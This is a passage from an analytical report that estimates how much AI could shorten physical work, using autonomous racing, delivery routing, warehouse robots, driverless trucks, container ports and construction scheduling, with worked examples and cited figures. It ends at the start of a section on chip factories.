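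| Imola, tests in 2026 | – | – | 0.85 | about 0.9% |

RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025) gives the times from Kvyat's race. In seconds, the gap in 2025 was less than a sixth of its 2024 size, but lap times also fell from about two minutes to one, evidently because the cars used a shorter course. As a share of lap time, the gap fell to a little under a third of its earlier size, which is still rapid progress for 18 months.

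The Munich car then went almost a second faster in the final against other AI cars, with a lap of 58.183 seconds according to The Race. The 1.58-second gap therefore overstates how far the AI was from Kvyat's best lap by the end of the day. The track, the tyres and the software settings may have contributed to the faster lap. TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* also says that the team was not eager to show everything the car could do in the days before the event.

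Other comparisons may overstate how well the AI does against humans. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in October 2025, a car from the Italian team Unimore lapped Yas Marina in 58.87 seconds, beating the 59.20 a professional driver had set while collecting data. A month later, Kvyat went 1.63 seconds faster than that driver, so the professional's time was well short of what a human could do.

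The Imola figure needs similar caution. NTU Singapore gives the benchmark as a lap by Super Formula driver Juju Noda and compares it with the fastest AI lap from nine days of tests. The table's figure of about 0.9 per cent is based on Unimore's best qualifying lap, which took 97.3 seconds. If Noda could have gone faster with more attempts, the real gap was larger. The fastest lap in the race took about 100 seconds.

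In September 2026, a Purdue University car became the first driverless car to lap Laguna Seca, in California, in under 88 seconds, according to the university's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca*. The record shows progress among driverless cars, but without a human lap in the same car, it doesn't show how much faster the car could go.

### Where the cars still lose time

Skilled drivers can find a car's limit in far fewer laps than an AI system. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026) compared a human with an AI system in a small student-built racing car. The driver had never driven the car or seen the track. Both set similar times on the first lap, when the driver skidded. The driver reached top pace by about the third lap. The AI system raised its speed gradually as it learned about the grip, and was still about three seconds slower on the tenth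 lap.

Werner, Oberhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Autonomy*, interviewed 11 racing drivers, data analysts and instructors about how people drive near a car's limit. They describe how drivers combine small cues from the car and track with past experience. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking of a software stack for autonomous racing* (2020), notes that human drivers seem to stray from the ideal line on purpose to keep testing how much grip they have. Following a planned line perfectly may not reveal that the track has become faster.

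The Munich team had to do much of this testing itself. Hoffmann and colleagues describe raising the car's target acceleration gradually, starting in slow corners and places with plenty of room to slide off safely. The team had two months and needed steps large enough to avoid wasting track time but not so large that they could wreck the car. Euronews' *Can AI race like a human?* (2026) describes the league's racing as constantly balancing speed and risk. Alec Pannunzio of the Purdue team said that even after dozens of hours of simulation, the team didn't know exactly how far it could push the car on the day.

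Cold tyres made this harder in 2024. Every session began with them, and the rules barred teams from touching the cars during official sessions. The Munich team measured how grip changed with temperature and used the result in its planning. In the final, its car could drive faster on cool tyres than the other cars, which helped it catch them after starting third.

The Munich controller lost some time because it simplified the limits of tyre grip, a problem a human driver would not have had. A tyre can use its grip to brake, to turn or to do some of both. For a simple tyre with equal grip in every direction, the possible combinations form a circle. The controller originally approximated the limits with a diamond, which is easy to compute with but excludes many combinations of braking and turning. When the car brakes and turns equally hard, a diamond inside the circle allows only 1/√2 of the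 grip, or 71 per cent. A regular octagon allows at least 92 per cent in every direction. Hoffmann and colleagues switched to an octagon, without changing any part of the car, and say it improved the lap time significantly.

The car also has to follow its plan accurately. On its fastest lap in the 2024 pre-qualification, it stayed within a metre of the planned path everywhere except at one corner. A metre is a lot when the fastest line runs beside the edge of the track. Part of the error was the same on every lap, so the team could allow for it by shifting the track limits in its calculations. Better control would make that unnecessary and let the car use more of the track.

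These are mostly problems of software and testing, so there is good reason to expect AI cars to match and then pass the best drivers. By how much is far less certain. If Kvyat was within 1 per cent of the car's limit, a perfect AI could gain only about 0.6 seconds a lap on him. Nobody has shown that he was that close, but professional drivers can find the limit in a few laps, so a gap of 10 per cent seems unlikely.

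### What a small margin is worth

Over a 20-lap race with 58-second laps, a car that is 1 per cent faster wins by almost 12 seconds, a comfortable margin, if it finishes. At Imola in 2026, Kinetiz won by 11 seconds with a car that had been 2.9 seconds, or about 3 per cent, slower than Unimore's in qualifying. Unimore was leading when a technical fault stopped its car, and PoliMOVE, running less than a second behind, hit it from the rear, according to PMW Magazine. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the Munich car had returned to the pits with a fault before the start.

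A 1 per cent difference would matter little in a quarry. If a truck needs an hour for each load, half of it driving and half loading, unloading and waiting, an AI that drove 2 per cent faster would save 36 seconds a load. In a ten-hour shift, the truck would move 10.1 loads instead of 10, or still only 10 if it spent the saved time waiting for the loader.

Comparisons with champions can understate the gain from using AI, because few firms employ champions. In the tests by Bosello and colleagues, two other professional pilots, both ranked in the top ten of their league, took 38 and 64 per cent longer per lap than Kim on average, so an AI that only matched Kim would still be much faster than either of them. Where ordinary operators' skill limits the pace of work, as it might in a difficult crane lift or a complicated excavation, AI could save far more than 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

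But much everyday work gives an operator little chance to use that skill. A lorry driver has to obey speed limits and protect the load, and hard braking wears tyres and wastes fuel. A perfect driver would arrive only slightly sooner than a competent one. Larger savings would have to come from choosing a better route, carrying a load on the way back, or keeping the lorry on the road for more hours of the day.

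## Logistics: what better planning gets from the same fleet

The most thoroughly studied of these savings comes from choosing better routes. In 1959 George Dantzig and John Ramser published a paper on dispatching trucks, and the problem, now called the *vehicle routing problem*, has been a standard test for planning software for decades. Each vehicle leaves a depot, delivers to some of the customers and returns. The planner tries to minimize the total distance while reaching every customer and keeping each vehicle within its capacity.

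### A five-stop example

A hypothetical depot has two vans that can carry three parcels each, and five customers, A to E, who want one parcel each. These are the distances by road, in kilometres:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| A | – | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | | – | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | | | – | 3 | 6 |
| D | | | | – | 4 |

One van has to make three stops and the other two. There are ten ways to divide the customers, and the van with three stops can take three different loops, since driving a loop backwards doesn't change its length. That makes 30 plans. The shortest sends one van to A and B (4 + 3 + 5 = 12 km) and the other to C, D and E (7 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18 km), or 30 km in total. The longest is 46 km long. A dispatcher might reasonably send the first van to A, B and C and the second to D and E, which is 33 km, or 10 per cent more than the shortest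 plan.

Anyone can check 30 plans, but a real delivery round has far too many. So planners usually judge a route by comparing its length with a *lower bound*, a distance that no plan can beat.

A simple lower bound for the example comes from adding up the shortest legs at each stop and at the depot. Every stop has one leg in and one leg out. The two shortest legs at A are 3 and 4 km, a total of 7 km, and the totals for B, C, D and E are 8, 8, 7 and 8 km. The two vans also make four legs to or from the depot, each to a different customer, and the four shortest add up to 19 km. The sum is 57 km, but it counts each leg twice, once at each end, so no plan can be shorter than half of it, or 28.5 km.

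The *optimality gap* is how far a plan is above the bound:

gap = (plan − bound) / bound

The gap for the 33 km plan is 15.8 per cent. The dispatcher knows, without having seen the best plan, that no other plan could save more than 4.5 km. The best plan actually saves 3 km. The bound is 1.5 km shorter than that plan, so even the best plan has a gap of 5.3 per cent.

Better software raises the bound. It first allows impossible plans that mix fractions of routes, such as half of one loop and half of another. These are much easier to optimise, and the best of them is never longer than the best real plan, so its length is a bound. The software then adds rules that exclude fractional plans and splits the problem into cases until the bound equals the length of the shortest real plan it has found, which proves that plan is optimal.

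### How close solvers come

*The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight solvers on three sets of test problems. The table gives the average gap for the best solver on each set and for OR-Tools, a free general-purpose package from Google.

| Test set | Customers per problem | Time per run | Best solver | OR-Tools |
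|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML | 100 | 1 minute | 0.003% | 1.5% |
| X | 100 to 1,000 | 10 minutes | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| XL | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2 hours | 0.07% | 6.8% |

The figures for the first set are true optimality gaps, because mathematicians have proved which plan is best for each of the 10,000 problems. They have done the same for 61 of the 100 problems in the X set, and nobody has improved on the best known plans for the other 39 since June 2021. The XL figures are less certain because they compare each solver with the best plan any of them produced, and the leading solver, AILS-II, produced 93 of those 100 plans.

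In a 30-day public contest in early 2026, teams submitted 1,932 improvements to the XL plans. The largest total improvement for any problem was 0.42 per cent, and only five of the 100 plans improved by 0.2 per cent or more. The winning team, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, used a large language model to rewrite parts of AILS-II. The team used about 117 years of processor time and held the best plan for 51 problems at the end. AI helped to beat the best existing methods, but the plans had very little room for improvement.

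A delivery firm that drives 100,000 km a day and already uses a leading solver would save about 80 km a day with perfect plans. A firm that drives the same distance but whose plans are 4 per cent too long could save 3,800 km a day. It could get nearly all of that by switching to a better solver such as AILS-II, whose code is public. An AI that could install the solver and connect it to the firm's orders might be worth more than one that could improve the solver.

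The test problems are also simpler than real deliveries. Vans travel in straight lines, traffic never changes, and the planner knows every order before the first van leaves.

### When the orders are uncertain

In the five-stop example, A, B and D might have ordered by nine o'clock, while E orders at ten on half of all days. Sending a van round A, B and D at nine takes 21 km, or 29 km in total if E then orders and a van has to go out again. Delivering to A and B first and holding D's parcel until ten takes 24 km if E doesn't order and 26 km if E does.

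Both policies average 25 km a day. A dispatcher who knew each morning whether E would order could choose the right one every time and average 23.5 km, 6 per cent less. With a forecast that was right four days out of five, the average would be 24.1 km, 3.6 per cent less. A better route solver would save nothing, because the extra distance comes from not knowing whether E will order.

Uncertainty therefore gives AI more room to improve plans than the test sets suggest. Queiroga and colleagues say that machine learning has already produced a new generation of efficient methods for problems in which orders arrive during the day or vary at random. But better methods can't recover the whole difference between a real plan and one made with hindsight, because some events can't be forecast, as when E decides by tossing a coin.

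### UPS and ORION

The parcel company UPS began developing a route planner called ORION in 2003, long before the present generation of AI. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by UPS employees, describes how ORION replaced a system from the 1970s. Under the old system, engineers drew a fixed "base route" through each area, and drivers adjusted it every day according to which customers had parcels.

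The first version of ORION searched for the cheapest order of stops that met the promised delivery times. In months of road tests, the team found its routes unusable. The routes changed completely from day to day, so drivers could not learn them and had to search the van for parcels. Shops and offices got their deliveries near the end of the day, just when the driver was due back to collect from them. The map also showed some customers in the wrong place.

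UPS gave the team 12 months to fix this or close the project. The team added limits on how far each customer could move from their usual place in the sequence of stops, and penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. These make a route longer on paper. During a demonstration ride in October 2007, the vice president of industrial engineering stopped the car and asked whether UPS had for years been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

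UPS expected ORION to save 100 million miles a year over the routes drivers had worked out for themselves, once all 55,000 of its American drivers were using it. If each driver works 250 days a year, that is 7.3 miles per driver per day. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* gives UPS's figure as 6 to 8 miles. At an average of 20 mph, 7.3 miles would take 22 minutes, or about 4 per cent of a day of eight or nine hours. Drivers spend most of the day on their 140 to 160 stops, which a shorter route doesn't speed up.

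All these figures come from UPS. A group that reported to its finance chief and had no stake in the project checked the savings. This was more independent than a review by the project team, but it was not an outside audit. ORION had cost about $295 million, and UPS put its total savings by December 2015 at $320 million. UPS expected it to save $300 to $400 million a year from then on.

ORION also solved only half of the vehicle routing problem. It chose the order in which each van made its stops, but UPS kept its existing method of assigning parcels to vans. In the five-stop example, a dispatcher who gave C to the first van could not get below 33 km, even with both loops optimised. UPS found that its planners assigned parcels better once ORION gave them accurate estimates of each driver's day, so depots continued to improve in their second year.

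Preparing the data was the slow part. Correcting the maps and records and training the driver took 17 working days per route at first, and six once the team had better tools. At six days per route, UPS's 700 deployment staff would need nearly two years to cover 55,000 routes. An AI that could correct maps from the vans' GPS records might have saved UPS more time than a better routing method. Even with good maps, some drivers beat ORION, and Holland and colleagues admit that it misses things a person would easily notice.

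### Robots in warehouses

Warehouse robots constantly get in each other's way, which delivery vans rarely do. In the largest warehouses, hundreds of robots can share a single floor as they carry shelves to the people who pick out orders, and the shortest route for one robot may block ten others.

Amazon announced in 2025 that a new AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate its million robots and improve their travel time by 10 per cent. The figure is Amazon's own forecast, and the announcement gives no baseline period or method of measurement.

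Amazon's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), tests something else. The researchers trained four versions of the model on records of robot movements, then had each predict the next 60 seconds on seven warehouse floors that it had not seen in training. They measured how well it predicted congestion, which they define as

delay = (actual travel time − free-flow time) / actual travel time

The free-flow time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. The best version's estimate of the delay was off by 3.4 per cent of its true value, and the worst was off by 187 per cent. The experiment didn't test whether the model could make the robots faster, though predicting a traffic jam is a useful step towards preventing it.

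The free-flow time is close to the physical minimum for a given set of trips. If trips average 100 seconds and would average 85 without congestion, perfect traffic control could save at most 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent improvement would remove two thirds of the delay. To save more, the software would have to choose shorter trips, for instance by sending the nearest robot or storing popular goods closer to the pickers.

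Faster trips don't raise output by the same percentage either. By Amdahl's law, if a robot spends 60 per cent of its time travelling, cutting travel time by 10 per cent would let it do about 6 per cent more jobs. If the pickers are the bottleneck, output wouldn't rise at all.

A more recent Amazon paper, *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), measures output directly. It deals with shelves that block the way to other shelves. A robot can shuffle the blocking shelf aside or carry it elsewhere on the floor. Carrying it away may seem better at the time but cause congestion later, so the settings that give the best individual plans may not be the ones that move the most goods. The researchers look for better settings by making small changes and measuring how throughput responds.

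The largest reported gains come from a simulation. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI agents based on language models rewrote a general-purpose planner to suit a model of one existing warehouse, and simulated throughput rose by 22 to 60 per cent. That is far more than anyone could gain on the standard delivery problems, partly because the agents started with software that nobody had adapted to the building, whereas delivery solvers have been tuned on public test sets for decades. Real robots can slip, stall or lose their way, so the gain on a working floor could be smaller. According to the paper, a change reaches physical robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it.

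Layout also matters a great deal. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports that one planner, tested on seven warehouse layouts, completed about 17 orders per robot per hour on the best and 9.5 on the worst. The worst layout had 32 robots, while another with 65 reached 11.9, so crowding doesn't fully explain the difference. Because the software was the same at every site, the buildings and their workloads must account for most of the variation. A percentage gain in one warehouse is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in another.

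### Driverless trucks and the limit on driving hours

A truck can also do more work if it spends less time parked. In the United States, a truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten consecutive hours off. On a 1,000-mile trip at 60 mph, a driver working alone covers 660 miles, rests for ten hours and drives the remaining 340, which takes 26.7 hours. A driverless truck could go straight through at the same speed in 16.7 hours, which is 37.5 per cent less time.

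The saving depends heavily on the distance. These times leave out fuel stops and shorter breaks.

| Trip at 60 mph | One driver (hours) | Driverless (hours) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 miles | 4 | 4 | none |
| 660 miles | 11 | 11 | none |
| 1,000 miles | 26.7 | 16.7 | 37.5% |
| 2,000 miles | 63.3 | 33.3 | 47% |

The full rules make the comparison slightly more favourable to the driverless truck. A driver also has to stop for 30 minutes after eight hours at the wheel, which makes the 1,000-mile trip that much longer. All 11 driving hours normally have to fall within 14 hours of starting work, so a driver who waits five hours at a loading bay has only nine left for driving. Better scheduling at the warehouse could recover the two lost driving hours without any change to the truck.

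Driverless trucks were hauling freight regularly in Texas in 2026. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes trucks run by the company Aurora on the 240 miles of motorway between Dallas and Houston. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched an autonomous service in the state. These trucks are still few compared with the millions of heavy trucks on American roads. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), the engineering firm Roush aims to be producing Aurora-equipped trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

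The rest rule limits how many trips a driver can make between Dallas and Houston in a day, though a single trip is too short for it to matter. If each trip takes four hours, one driver can make two before reaching the limit, since a third would bring the driving time to 12 hours. A driverless truck that needs another hour per trip to swap trailers, refuel and pass inspection could make almost five trips in 24 hours. It would carry more than twice as much freight per day at the same speed, provided enough loads were waiting at both ends.

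The extra use would wear the truck out sooner. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Aurora's new hardware should last a million miles. A truck running at 60 mph for 20 hours a day would cover that distance in two years and three months. If each truck made more trips, a firm would need fewer trucks at any one time, but each truck would still last the same number of miles.

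People can get much the same gain without AI. Two drivers can finish the 1,000-mile trip in about 16.7 hours if one rests in the cab while the other drives. For shorter trips, a firm can give the truck to a fresh driver at the end of each shift. Firms often do neither, because the second driver costs money and not every load is urgent. The driverless truck's advantage over a pair of drivers is therefore mainly its lower cost, which could make non-stop trips, now a premium service, normal.

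An earlier arrival is useful only if someone is there to unload. If a driverless truck and a lone driver both leave at 08:00 on Monday for a warehouse that is open from 08:00 to 18:00, the driverless truck arrives at 00:40 on Tuesday and waits until 08:00. The lone driver arrives at 10:40, so the ten-hour lead shrinks to two hours and 40 minutes. If both leave at 18:00 on Monday instead, the driverless truck arrives at 10:40 on Tuesday, but the lone driver arrives after closing time and has to wait until 08:00 on Wednesday, which extends the lead to more than 21 hours.

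### Why automated ports have often been slower

Automation has often made container ports slower, though they might seem ideal for it. They do the same few movements all day, on private land, with standard steel boxes.

King (2019) reports a survey of port companies by the consultancy McKinsey. The companies had expected automation to raise productivity by 10 to 35 per cent, but productivity fell by 7 to 15 per cent. Operating costs fell by 15 to 35 per cent, also less than many had hoped. One executive said that cranes at fully automated terminals averaged a little over 20 moves an hour, while many conventional terminals managed more than 35.

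ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency* summarises a later report from CENIT, a transport research centre in Barcelona, which also found reduced productivity in recent research and industry data on automated terminals. According to CIMNE, the researchers combined interviews with a comparison of productivity rates and the World Bank's index of port performance. Only about 5 per cent of the world's terminals were automated, so the comparison rests on a small group. Ports may also have automated because they were already slow or had expensive labour, which would make automation look worse than it is.

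Operators have reasons to automate besides speed, including lower costs per container and better use of land, according to METRANS. An operator may still be content with a port that handles containers more slowly but much more cheaply.

The ship-to-shore crane limits how fast a port can unload. It has to lower its frame onto a container, lock on, lift, travel and set the container down. If that takes at least 95 seconds, the crane can make at most 38 moves an hour, however well a computer plans the yard behind it. But conventional terminals already reach about that rate with human operators, while automated ones average little more than 20, so most of the automated terminals' lost time must come from something other than crane speed.

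Exceptions are a likely cause. A container may have a damaged corner, a jammed lock or a number the cameras can't read. Suppose a crane needs 100 seconds for a normal move, and one move in 50 goes wrong. If a worker nearby can fix the problem in two minutes, the crane still averages 35 moves an hour. If staff first have to shut down the machines in that area so that someone can enter safely, and the whole interruption takes 20 minutes, the average falls to 29. Automation can therefore be slower than people even if it handles 98 per cent of moves without a problem.

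We can learn only a limited amount about AI from the port evidence, because most of these terminals run on fixed rules written years ago. A system that could recognise a jammed lock and send a robot to free it might recover most of the lost moves. The terminal would then match good conventional ones, but the cranes would limit how far it could outperform them. Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned* reports the International Transport Forum's finding that productivity gains are confined to gateway terminals, which serve their own region, with consistent volumes. Freight News adds that controlling cranes from an office has had mixed results.

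After cranes unload a ship, the containers have to leave the port by road or rail. If a ship brings 3,000 containers, the cranes unload 150 an hour, and trucks and trains take away 60 an hour, the ship can leave after 20 hours but the last container leaves after 50. Cranes that unloaded 200 an hour would free the ship five hours sooner, but the last container would still leave after 50 hours, and the yard would hold up to 2,100 containers instead of 1,800. In a fuller yard, machines have to move more containers to reach the one a truck has come for, which can slow everything down. An AI that booked trucks through the night could clear the yard sooner with the same cranes, as long as inland warehouses were open to receive the containers.

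## Construction and manufacturing: how much of the time is physically necessary

A late truck, a missing permit, an absent electrician or a concrete slab that hasn't hardened can each hold up a building site. Suppose a developer takes 600 days to build a small block of flats, from the planning application until the first tenant moves in. The figures below are invented and cover only time on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the length of the whole job.

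| What is happening | Days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for permits | 150 |
| Excavation and foundations | 40 |
| Lifting and fixing the frame | 60 |
| Concrete hardening | 40 |
| Fitting out (walls, pipes, wiring, finishes) | 130 |
| Waiting for parts or crews | 120 |
| Rework | 40 |
| Final inspections | 20 |

Machines set the pace for about 100 of the 600 days. An excavator and a crane that worked twice as fast would shorten the job to 550 days. A planner who eliminated the rework and the waiting for parts and crews would cut it to 440 days with the original machines, and a permit office that took 30 days instead of 150 would cut it further, to 320. Fitting out would then be the longest item, and its speed depends mostly on how fast people work with their hands.

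Builders can also have some of the concrete harden during other work, so that it doesn't delay the project. Ordinary concrete takes about a week to reach two thirds of its four-week strength. Factories that make concrete panels heat them so that each one can come out of its mould the next day. The panels then gain strength in a yard while the site crew digs the foundations.

### How building workers spend the day

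Researchers measure how workers spend their time on building sites by work sampling, in which an observer walks round at random moments and notes what each worker is doing. If workers are laying bricks or fixing pipes in 400 of 1,000 observations, they spend about 40 per cent of their time on *direct work*, the part that adds something to the building. *What a Waste of Time* (Wandahl, Neve and Lerche, 2021) collected 474 measurements of this share made since the 1970s and found an average of 43.6 per cent.

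The same workers couldn't necessarily build more than twice as fast, because some tasks that don't count as production are still necessary. *Breakdown Work Sampling* (Salling, Pérez and Wandahl, 2022) reports 2,100 observations of 22 carpenters renovating flats in Odense, Denmark. The carpenters spent 29 per cent of their time on production, 29 per cent on preparation, 17 per cent on moving tools and materials, 13 per cent on talking, 10 per cent on walking and 3 per cent on waiting. Measuring with a ruler alone took up a tenth of the day, and a carpenter who skipped it would cut panels to the wrong size.

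Better planning could still help. Carrying tools took 9 per cent of the carpenters' time. If they never had to walk, wait or carry tools, they could do the same work in 78 per cent of the time, or produce 28 per cent more in the same time. The first hour of the day had the most room for improvement, because the carpenters spent only 13 per cent of it on production, compared with 42 per cent between 11 and 12 o'clock. They spent much of that first hour carrying things to where they were needed, which a delivery the evening before might have avoided.

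The share of time spent on direct work varies widely between sites. The slides for Wandahl and colleagues' study show individual measurements from under 10 per cent to over 90. Some of the variation arises because some studies count measuring as direct work and others don't. If it counted, the Danish carpenters' share would be 39 per cent instead of 29.

*Determining the Relationship between Direct Work and Construction Labor Productivity* (Neve, Wandahl and colleagues, 2020) compares 313 of the North American measurements with construction productivity in the United States and Canada from 1972 to 2010. It finds a statistically significant link and estimates that 36 more seconds of direct work per hour could add $5.4 billion a year to the economy. But two measures that both change over the same four decades can be correlated without one causing the other. *Why do work sampling studies in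 construction?* compares a study of Scandinavian plumbing work with a similar one from 20 years earlier, and concludes that work sampling is of little value for measuring productivity, though useful for discussing improvements.

The method also misses a lot of waiting, because observers count only workers who are present. If a flat stands empty for three weeks while the electrician works on another site, the observers record no waiting. The Danish carpenters' figure of 3 per cent is therefore compatible with long delays to the flats.

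### Four famous records

Some builders have finished in a small fraction of the usual time. The reported times cover different things, however.

| Project | Reported time | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire State Building, New York, 1930–31 | Under a year | First steel column to completion | Earlier design, demolition and foundations |
| Mini Sky City, Changsha, 2015 | 19 days | Assembling 57 storeys | Making the parts, the foundations and a long halt |
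| Huoshenshan Hospital, Wuhan, 2020 | About 10 days | Work on the site up to handover | Making the standard modules |
| Colossus data centre, Memphis, 2024 | 122 days | "Start to finish", according to Elon Musk | Building the factory that houses it, and the full grid supply |

The Empire State Building took about 20 months, including design. *Building Fast and Slow*, an essay comparing it with the World Trade Center, attributes much of the speed to simple, repeated parts. The building has 5,704 aluminium panels below its windows, in only 18 variations. The architects also tried to keep the trades independent, so that a delay in one would not hold up the rest. Demolition of the hotel on the site began two days after the contractor joined, before the preliminary designs were complete. Engineers designed each level of steel a month before the order was due at the mill. Small railways carried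 materials across every floor. The city helped by changing its building code to allow stronger steel.

This was less exceptional in 1930 than it seems now. The Chrysler Building took 20 months, and the Empire State's contractor was already putting up a 70-storey bank in less than a year. In Bluebeam's *The Empire State Building construction*, the consultant Sean Graystone says nobody could repeat the feat in downtown New York today. Cranes are much better than they were in 1930, so slow machines can't be the reason. Modern towers need far more wiring, ventilation and fire protection, and their builders face stricter safety rules and longer approvals.

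Comparing the Empire State Building with the World Trade Center, which took more than ten years from conception, is a poor way to judge how much time the Empire State's builders saved, because the Trade Center was a much larger job. *Building Fast and Slow Part IV* puts its excavation at 1.2 million cubic yards, almost the internal volume of the Empire State Building, in ground where the Hudson River could flood the hole. The Trade Center also went through years of political argument and lawsuits, while the Empire State's developers had contractors clearing the site within four months of the first idea, according to *Building Fast and Slow Part II*.

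The Chinese company Broad Group did most of the work on Mini Sky City in a factory. Workers spent about four and a half months making the tower's 2,736 modules, then assembled them at three storeys a day. They put up the first 20 storeys in 2014, stopped for months in a dispute over the height, and added the other 37 early the next year. The tower took more than five months, counting the factory work but not the halt. That is still fast, as towers of this height commonly take two years or more.

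Design of the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan Hospital in Wuhan began three days after the city's lockdown on 23 January 2020, and the builders handed the hospital over on 2 February, according to *Emergency Management of Medical Wastewater in Hospitals Specializing in Infectious Diseases*. *Medical resources and coronavirus disease (COVID-19) mortality rate* gives the construction time as ten days, which fits those dates only if crews were on the site before the design began. They could start early because they were following the model of a 1,000-bed hospital that Beijing had built in seven days during the 2003 SARS epidemic.

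A second hospital, Leishenshan, took 12 days according to *The health and economic impact of constructing temporary field hospitals*, and 11 days from the decision to the first patients according to *A Specialized Clinical Laboratory Center for the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. Both hospitals used standard container modules, according to *Analysis of factors affecting the construction duration*. The state also had powers that an ordinary developer lacks. Authorities in such an emergency may seize land, materials and labour, according to Zhu, Wang and Li (2023) in *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction*.

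Ordinary hospitals take years to build, but they have to last for decades. Leishenshan, one of the Wuhan hospitals, closed after 67 days. The Wuhan hospitals are therefore much better evidence of how quickly a determined government can provide beds than of how quickly it could build a permanent hospital.

Colossus is a data centre that Musk's company xAI built to train its AI models. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk as saying that the site, with 100,000 processors, took 122 days to build. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI saved time by using a closed Electrolux factory. *The Race for the Warm Shell* reports that the first rack of computers arrived only 19 days before training began, so most of the 122 days went on preparing the building and its power.

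The newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything* starts the count in December 2023, when the factory was sold. By that count, Colossus took about nine months to start running and eleven to get approval for 150 megawatts of grid power. In the meantime, xAI ran gas turbines on the site. Environmental groups objected, and the county permitted 15 turbines only after months of dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*.

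A fairer comparison is with other AI data centres. Bisnow cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that xAI's second Memphis site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while similar projects by other companies took about 15 months. Since the companies could all buy much the same equipment, most of the extra nine months was not physically necessary, though xAI saved some of that time by taking legal and environmental risks that others might refuse.

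People remember these projects because they were fast. Broad also planned to build a 202-storey tower within months, but never got beyond early work on the site. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that only 8.5 per cent of those in his database finished both on time and on budget. Like Kvyat's lap in Abu Dhabi, a record build shows that the physical minimum is no longer than the time it took, but not how often an ordinary builder with ordinary permits could come close.

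### Paying for a shorter schedule

All four builders could spend heavily to finish sooner, but whether this works depends on which step they spend the money on. In the invented house from the start of the report, the slab took 12 days, the walls 6 and the roof 4. A workshop made the wall frames in 5 days during the slab work, so the house took 22 days in total.

Suppose a quicker-setting mix costs $300 for each day it saves and can cut the slab to five days. A second crew can take up to two days off the wall work for $500 a day, and extra roofers can save one day for $800. Each day off the schedule saves $600 in rent and supervision.

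| Change, each added to the ones above | Days | Total extra cost | Site costs saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | – | – | – |
| Quicker-setting slab | 15 | $2,100 | $4,200 | $2,100 |
| Second crew on the walls | 13 | $3,100 | $5,400 | $2,300 |
| Extra roofers | 12 | $3,900 | $6,000 | $2,100 |

The cheapest schedule takes 13 days. Cutting it to 12 costs $200 more than it saves, which a family might refuse to pay but a government in an epidemic would readily pay. No amount of money could cut it to 11 days with these methods.

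Extra workers also get in each other's way. Two electricians can wire a small room faster than one, but ten can't all reach the walls. Longer hours help until people tire and make mistakes. In 1980 the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, concluded from limited data that a crew working 60-hour weeks for more than about two months would finish later than if it had worked 40-hour weeks. Paul Starrett, one of the Empire State Building's contractors, blamed the strain of the job for a severe nervous breakdown.

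Planners have been able to calculate such trade-offs since the late 1950s, when engineers at the chemical company DuPont helped to develop the critical path method. The method ran on computers far weaker than a modern phone, yet it helped to cut the average maintenance shutdown at DuPont's works in Louisville, Kentucky, from 125 hours to 78, a 38 per cent reduction.

### What AI scheduling tools add

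Companies that sell AI scheduling software promise savings of a similar kind. ALICE Technologies, whose software generates and compares many possible building schedules, has claimed that it reduces project time by an average of 17 per cent. The figure is hard to check because a developer builds each project only once. If the original schedule was poor, or included spare weeks that the builder would not have used, the time saved on site could be much less than 17 per cent. A convincing test would assign the software at random to half of a large group of similar projects, but independent tests of that kind are rare.

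Researchers have good evidence on the mathematical part of the job, which is finding the shortest schedule when steps have to follow a certain order and share a few crews or machines. Since the 1990s, they have tested scheduling methods on a public library of projects. The shortest possible schedules are known for the 480 projects with 30 steps, and the best quick methods come within about 0.1 per cent of them on average. In 1999, Rainer Kolisch found that commercial planning packages produced schedules several per cent longer than necessary. A better solver could therefore shorten schedules somewhat for a builder with basic software, but hardly at all for one who already has a good solver, much as in delivery routing.

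The test projects assume that every step takes exactly as long as planned. On a real site, a step often can't start until several trades have finished, so one late trade can delay it. If ten trades each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is only 35 per cent. Raising each trade's chance to 95 per cent would raise the combined chance to 60 per cent.

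AI might help most here. A system that read every supplier's emails and checked photographs of the site each evening could warn of a late window order weeks before the installers arrived, or spot a misplaced pipe while it was still cheap to move. Some companies, such as nPlan in London, already train models on past schedules to predict which steps will run late. Most of the published results come from these companies and their customers, so it isn't yet clear how much time the predictions save.

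### Why a chip spends months in the factory

Chip factories have few of the surprises of a building site, but wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, still spend most of their time there waiting. The factories repeat the same recipe thousands of times in very clean rooms, and software tracks every wafer.

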